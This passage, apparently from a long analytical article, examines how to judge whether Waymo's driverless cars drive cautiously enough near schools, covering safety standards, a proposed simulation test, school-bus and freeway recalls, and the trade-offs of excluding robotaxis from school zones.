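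Britain has put Koopman's comparison into law. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must write its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". British courts already use almost the same phrase in careless-driving cases, where they consider both what a driver should have noticed and what the driver actually knew. A court that applied the same reasoning to the Waymo would probably take into account that the car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school. But the phrase doesn't specify a speed either, so a developer and a regulator could agree on the standard and still disagree about whether 17 mph was slow enough.

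UN Regulation No. 157, the most established of the UN rules, covers automated lane-keeping. It forbids systems from causing collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. The regulation includes a model of a skilled human driver, similar to NIEON, who begins to brake 0.75 seconds after perceiving a risk. It applies only to roads where pedestrians and cyclists are banned, so it is of little use for judging caution on a school street. A broader UN regulation for other roads was still a draft at the start of 2026.

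| Standard | What it judges | Whether the approach counts | Whether it gives a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIEON | The response once a conflict begins | No | Yes, for response time |
| NHTSA, "appropriate caution" | Whether the ADS has a safety defect | Yes | No |
| NTSB, probable cause | Why this crash happened | Yes, if it contributed | No |
| UK Act, "careful and competent" | Safety compared with good human drivers | Almost certainly | No |
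| UN Regulation No. 157 | Preventable collisions, on motorway-type roads | In part | Yes, for response time |

Only the models of human response have numbers attached, which probably explains why a company prefers to quote them.

### Where the two US investigations stand

Neither agency has announced a conclusion. On 7 September 2026, the NTSB's page still described every aspect of the crash as under investigation. The latest news of NHTSA's inquiry is a passing mention in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026), an Engadget article of 9 November about a separate inquiry into school buses. It reports no outcome for Santa Monica.

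NHTSA has asked for evidence that could settle much of the argument. In questions reproduced in Waymo's reply, the agency requests video of the 30 seconds before contact, along with a rendering of the car's planned path, its speed and where it predicted other people would go. At 17 mph, the car would travel about 750 feet in 30 seconds, so the recording should include the turn from Pearl Street. It would show whether the car was slowing for the queue or still gaining speed.

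The agency also asked for every test or simulation related to the crash, with the measures and criteria Waymo used. If the company has tested its cars' approach speed outside a school, the result should be in its answer, which isn't public.

### What fleet statistics can and can't show

Waymo's overall record with pedestrians looks good. In 2025, its researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would be expected to have. The company produced that figure itself, though it used crash reports that the law requires it to file.

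Newer counts come from a dashboard that Matthew Raifman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley built from government data. It lists 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 in 2026 up to early October, according to the L.A. Times article *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). More than 80% of the 2026 crashes caused no apparent injury, and in 82 of them the Waymo was stopped.

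The newspaper doesn't give a separate count for pedestrians, but reports that 149 of the 186 crashes involved a passenger vehicle, 11 a heavy truck and 2 a first responder's vehicle. If no crash is in two groups, that leaves at most 24 for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and everything else. These counts rose as Waymo put more cars on the road, and calculating a crash rate requires dividing them by the miles driven. In August, a Waymo was one of the vehicles in a crash that killed a pedestrian in Dallas, although it didn't appear to be at fault.

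A fleet can have a low average injury rate and still be more dangerous than human drivers in some settings. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians over some distance, one of them at a school drop-off. A fleet with 92% fewer injuries would injure 8. If 5 of those 8 were at drop-offs, the fleet would injure five times as many pedestrians there as human drivers would, despite the 92% overall reduction. Nothing suggests that Waymo's record looks like this, but the average can't rule it out.

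By the same arithmetic, Waymo's critics can infer very little from one injured child about how its cars drive in general. Koopman argues that the public will judge such companies crash by crash anyway. He may be right about the public, but neither an excellent record nor a single crash, which could be bad luck, is enough to show whether a company's cars drive cautiously enough past schools.

Crash figures also leave out nearly everything relevant to caution. If a car passes a school drop-off too fast and no child steps out, nobody files a report and the trip counts as safe. Judging caution requires measuring the car's speed whether or not there is a crash.

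### A test with matched scenes

Luo and colleagues, and Cercola and colleagues, have used pairs of scenes that are identical except for a hazard. A tester could assess caution the same way by changing a cue instead of the hazard and recording the car's speed before any hazard is visible.

The tester first simulates a street like 24th Street, with a 25 mph limit and five vehicles stopped in the opposite lane. The ADS starts about 100 metres away and chooses its own speed, because a speed set by the tester would repeat the flaw Koopman found in NIEON.

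Each new scene then differs from an earlier one in a single respect. The speeds in the table are placeholders.

| Scene | Compared with | The one difference | To pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday, 8:30 | – | – | At least 20 mph |
| Friday, 8:30 | Sunday | The day | At most 15 mph |
| Friday with an SUV | Friday | The fourth vehicle is tall | At least 2 mph slower |
| Friday with children | Friday | Two children stand on the pavement | At least 2 mph slower |
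| Friday with a red SUV | Friday with an SUV | The paint | Within 1 mph |

Without the Sunday scene, a car that drives slowly everywhere would pass easily. The red SUV tests whether the car is responding to danger rather than to any change in the scene. Cues can also reinforce or duplicate each other, so the tester should run combinations. Five yes-or-no cues make 32 scenes, and 20 runs of each make 640 runs, which a simulator can easily handle. If the car's speed varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1.5 mph, 20 runs per scene will show a 2 mph difference between scenes quite clearly.

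The tester records the car's speed and its distance from the queue at the last moment before any part of a child could be visible. A child then comes out in only half the runs. Up to that moment, the car's speed should be the same whether or not a child is about to appear. If the car is slower when one is, either the simulator has leaked information about the child to the car or the sensors have detected a real cue, such as feet under the SUV. In the second case, the tester has set the measuring point too late.

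After the child appears, the test is an ordinary test of reactions, and a reference driver is useful again. But the reference driver should start at the speed the criteria allow, not the speed the ADS chose. If the criteria allow 15 mph, an ADS that arrives at 17 mph would have to do better than a reference driver who arrives at 15 mph.

Somebody other than the developer should set the pass marks and publish them before the first run. The stopping distances and measurements of careful drivers would help in choosing them, but the choice also depends on how much delay people will accept to make a collision less likely. The tester should also keep some scenes secret, because a developer who knows all of them can tune the car to slow down for exactly those streets.

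A car can pass in simulation and fail on the road, so an inspector should also check the fleet's logs. Waymo's cars presumably drive the same school blocks on Fridays and Sundays, which allows a rough comparison between drop-off time on a Friday and the same hour on a Sunday. Traffic will differ between the two days, but if the fleet passes a school at the same speed on both when the road ahead is clear, it probably isn't responding to drop-off time.

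Waymo could run a version of this test on the crash itself, using its recording from 23 January. It could replay the turn onto 24th Street in simulation, once with the day changed to Sunday and once with the school removed from the map. If the car still reached 17 mph beside the queue both times, neither the day of the week nor the school had slowed it down.

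## Restricting where and when the car drives

A developer whose car fails such a test can improve the driving policy, but that may take months. Until then, the developer can narrow the ODD to keep the car out of conditions it handles badly. The restrictions can cover places (no streets beside a school), hours (no trips at drop-off time) or types of road (no freeways). An operator can apply any of these restrictions before a trip starts by refusing the booking or planning another route.

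Other conditions, such as a flooded underpass or a line of cones, only turn up during the trip. The car then has to detect that it is leaving its ODD and respond.

### Monitoring the domain during a trip

An ADS's measurements of conditions such as rain or visibility are noisy, so engineers would normally set the trigger a little inside the real ODD limit and wait for several readings in a row. A wide margin causes needless stops, and a long wait lets the car travel farther before it responds. At 17 mph, a car travels 50 feet while waiting for two seconds of consistent readings. The car's sensors also can't detect a storm two miles ahead, so the operator has to follow forecasts and closure notices and send new limits to the fleet.

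The best response depends on how early the warning comes. If there is a turning before the boundary, the car can reroute, and the passenger may hardly notice. Otherwise it can pull over, though the kerb outside a school is usually full at drop-off. It can stop in its lane almost anywhere, but this blocks the road, and on a freeway another car may hit it from behind.

The car can also ask a remote agent for help. This works best once the car has stopped, because in the ten seconds it might wait for an answer, it would travel 250 feet at 17 mph and about 950 feet at 65 mph. The agent can be wrong, too. According to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a Waymo stopped behind a school bus in January 2026, then drove on after an agent mistakenly confirmed that no children were present. Head Topics is a news aggregator, so this detail needs confirming. If it is accurate, the agent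 should have checked the bus's signals, because drivers have to wait for them whether or not they can see a child.

More fundamentally, monitoring reacts only to conditions outside the ODD. Stopped school buses are common in American cities, and nothing suggests that Waymo's ODD excluded them. Even a perfect monitor would therefore not have reacted when a car drove past one. NHTSA asked Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) whether the cars in its school-bus incidents had been inside their ODD, and under what criteria a car or a remote agent could decide to pass a stopped bus.

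### The school buses of Atlanta and Austin

Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading on a two-lane road without a median. The bus signals this with flashing red lights and a stop arm that swings out from its side.

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove round the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued down the road past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and described the incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened.

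The school district in Austin, Texas, which has cameras on its buses, documented 19 such incidents. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal. The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the usual pick-up and drop-off times. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked the company on 24 November in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether it had done so or planned to. The restriction would have fitted easily into an ODD, since NHTSA's definition of the term includes time-of-day limits.

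By then Waymo had changed its software. Its filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a release dated 20 August that changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was holding the bus up and drive on to get out of its way. Waymo installed a correction on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions.

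Waymo announced the recall on 5 December. It said it believed the software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service in school districts (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

Waymo can't have had much evidence from the road for that confidence. At most about a dozen school days had passed since it finished installing the fix. The 12 citations had come between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly one every three school days. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of ten school days without a citation would have been about 4%. But if the fix had prevented only half of the violations, the chance would have been about 20%. Waymo would have needed around 20 school days without a citation to rule out a fix that was only half effective with the same confidence.

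The violations continued. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that on 19 December a Waymo in Austin drove through the opposing lane while a child was preparing to cross to a waiting bus. By late January the Austin district had counted 23 incidents and had repeated its request. Atlanta's schools, which had asked for the same restriction, had recorded nine since May 2025. If any of those nine happened before the August release, Waymo's explanation doesn't account for them. The NTSB opened its own investigation into the Austin incidents on 23 January, the day of the Santa Monica crash.

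Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, replied that the cars safely handled thousands of school-bus encounters a week and did better than human drivers. He may be right, since Blad cites a survey-based estimate that American drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year. But a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter, which neither figure gives. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many times each of its cars has encountered a stopped bus.

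In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that period, and police can issue a citation only if somebody records the violation.

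On 24th Street, the Waymo would have had to infer the danger from weak cues. A school bus, by contrast, gives an explicit signal, and the law specifies exactly what a driver must do. In the fault Waymo described, the cars recognised the bus and slowed or stopped for it, then moved off because the system gave too much weight to keeping out of the way. Recognising the hazard and knowing the rule were not enough to make the cars wait, because a change to one part of the software had disrupted behaviour that depended on another part. The hours restriction that Austin wanted would have protected students during those hours, whichever software version the cars were running.

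A drawback of the request was that Waymo couldn't show its fix worked at school times if its fleet stayed off the road then. Waymo could have addressed this by sending out cars with trained drivers behind the wheel during those hours.

### Floods, roadworks and freeways

In 2026, Waymo was more willing to restrict its service for other hazards, and California eventually imposed its own restriction. Waymo's filings with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describe the flood and roadworks restrictions. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports the state's order.

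| Restriction | Trigger | Who imposed it | Scope | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded roads (May recall) | On 20 April an empty car detected floodwater on a 40 mph road and drove on at reduced speed | Waymo, the same day | Times and places with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads | None stated; Waymo was still developing a final remedy |
| Freeway construction zones (June recall) | Six cars entered closed zones in Phoenix in April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May | Waymo, in April and again on 19 May | Driverless freeway driving | Waymo had to find the causes and address them |
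| California freeways | Three cars entered a closed section of US 101 on 5 November, and another tried to pass police who were slowing traffic the next day | California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), on 11 November | All driverless service and testing on the state's freeways | Waymo must show the DMV that its corrections work |

Keeping cars off flooded roads was a sensible stopgap. The car had detected the water but responded too weakly, so keeping it away from such roads avoided the danger while engineers worked on the response. However, the restriction depended on predicting where roads would flood. In May, after the restriction was in place, Waymo had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News.

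Waymo lifted its freeway restriction on 25 June, 37 days after imposing it. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better and to slow the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Slowing the car in this way is a form of run-time restriction. Waymo also gave its remote agents more scope to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* reported that passengers in Phoenix got freeway rides back before those in other cities.

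The problem came back in the autumn. Eleven cars entered closed freeway lanes after 1 October, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three did so on 9 November, three days after Waymo had narrowed its operating conditions to keep cars away from closures. The company later recalled about 4,500 vehicles.

That sequence explains why the DMV chose such a broad restriction. An operator can obey "no freeways" with only a map, but to obey "no freeways where lanes are closed" it must know about every closure, including cones that a road crew put out an hour ago. Similarly, an operator can obey "avoid these streets from 7:45 to 8:45" near a school with a list and a clock, but "avoid streets with a drop-off in progress" requires the car to recognize a drop-off, which it may not be able to do.

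The restrictions also differ in who decides whether the problem is fixed. In June, Waymo judged its own fix good enough, and cars were driving through cones again within months. Under the November order, the company has to convince the DMV that its driverless cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road hazards. The DMV hasn't published a pass mark, such as a number of closures that cars must get past without error, so outsiders can't tell how demanding the review will be.

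The order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo has also suspended commercial freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported. The restriction was still in force in late November, and nobody had said when driverless rides would return, according to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita's *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*.

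Keeping robotaxis off freeways can change the route, length and price of rides, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. It probably also sends more robotaxis past schools, since trips that would have used a freeway use ordinary streets instead.

Austin's school district lacked the DMV's power, so it could only make a request to Waymo and then look for legal recourse when the company refused. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told Blad that federal law sets standards for vehicles rather than drivers, which leaves state legislatures to deal with how computer drivers behave in traffic.

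### The price of excluding schools

The simplest way to keep driverless cars away from school drop-offs would be to draw a circle round every school and ban them from it. A circle with a radius of 200 metres has an area of π × 0.2², or 0.126 km². San Francisco has about 121 km² of land, and its public school district runs roughly 120 schools. The circles would add up to

120 × 0.126 ≈ 15.1 km²

or about 12.5% of the city, before allowing for overlap. If the schools were scattered at random, overlap would reduce the share to a little under 12%. Private schools might add another 100 circles and bring the total to about 23% before overlap.

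These figures are for zones measured from a single point at each school. If the operator measured 200 metres from the edge of a square site 100 metres wide, each zone would cover about 0.216 km², and the zones around public schools alone would take up 21% of the city.

The share of land also understates the effect on trips. With 12% of the city excluded, about 22% of trips would start or end inside a circle, assuming that start and end points are spread evenly. Those passengers would have to walk to the edge or find another ride. Many more trips would need a detour. A straight 5 km trip passes within 200 metres of everything in a strip of about 2.1 km², and San Francisco has about one public school per square kilometre, so the trip would cross two circles on average. Only about one trip in eight would cross none. Some of the blocked streets would be main roads, where a car passing 150 metres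 from a school may be far from any child getting out of a car.

Limiting the ban to certain hours as well makes it much less restrictive. Two one-hour windows on 180 school days come to 360 hours a year, or 4.1% of all hours.

| Exclusion | Share of the city | Share of the year | Share of city-hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles round schools, at all times | 12.5% | 100% | 12.5% |
| Whole city, at school times | 100% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
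| Circles round schools, at school times | 12.5% | 4.1% | 0.5% |

The last column understates how much service the school-time exclusions would remove, because more people want a taxi at 8 a.m. than at 3 a.m. But even if demand at school times were three times the average, excluding the circles would remove about 1.5% of the service, compared with 12% for excluding the whole city.

Both kinds of hours-only exclusion would have kept the Waymo off 24th Street on 23 January, but neither would cover a school event that wasn't on the calendar. The circles would also leave out most of the danger in Austin, because school buses stop near children's homes, often a long way from any school. That is a good argument for the district's wider request, at least until Waymo could show that its fix worked.

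### Who would drive instead

Excluding robotaxis from a street doesn't remove the trips. Some passengers would walk or take a bus, but many would call a taxi with a human driver, who could also hit a child. Let r be the rate at which driverless cars injure people near schools, divided by the rate for human drivers there, and let f be the share of excluded trips that a human driver takes over. If the trips are equally long, the exclusion reduces injuries only when

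r > f

Waymo claims its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes overall than human drivers (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). If that held near schools, r would be 0.18, and the exclusion would cause more injuries than it prevented if human drivers took over more than 18% of the trips, as they probably would. But a fleet's average is weak evidence about school drop-offs. If driverless cars were more dangerous there than human drivers, r would be above 1 and the exclusion would reduce injuries no matter who took over the trips.

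The decision is much easier when a robotaxi is empty, as the Jaguar on 24th Street was. Nobody needs a replacement ride, so f is close to zero and almost any risk justifies a detour. An operator could route empty cars around schools at drop-off time with very little downside. It could also drop passengers off a few streets away, so that the car isn't outside the school when it becomes empty.

If every robotaxi avoided 24th Street, more of them would use the streets on either side, where parents may park because the school's street is full. The operator would need to check those streets before sending extra traffic down them.

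### Just outside the boundary

Any boundary leaves some danger outside it, as the 15 mph zone on 24th Street did. The 200-metre circle would have included the place where the girl was hit, a short distance from the school. But NHTSA described the crash as "within two blocks" of the school, and two long city blocks can be much longer than 200 metres.

Moving the boundary outwards quickly enlarges the restricted area, which grows with the square of the radius. Extending the circle from 200 to 300 metres adds a ring of 0.157 km², which is larger than the original circle. For San Francisco's public schools, the total would rise from 12.5% of the city to 28%, again without accounting for overlap between circles. The extra ring would probably also contain fewer children per street than the circle inside it, so restricting each additional hectare would improve safety less.

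In the outer ring, a lower speed is a better precaution than a ban, because it adds only seconds to a trip and the car can still pick people up.
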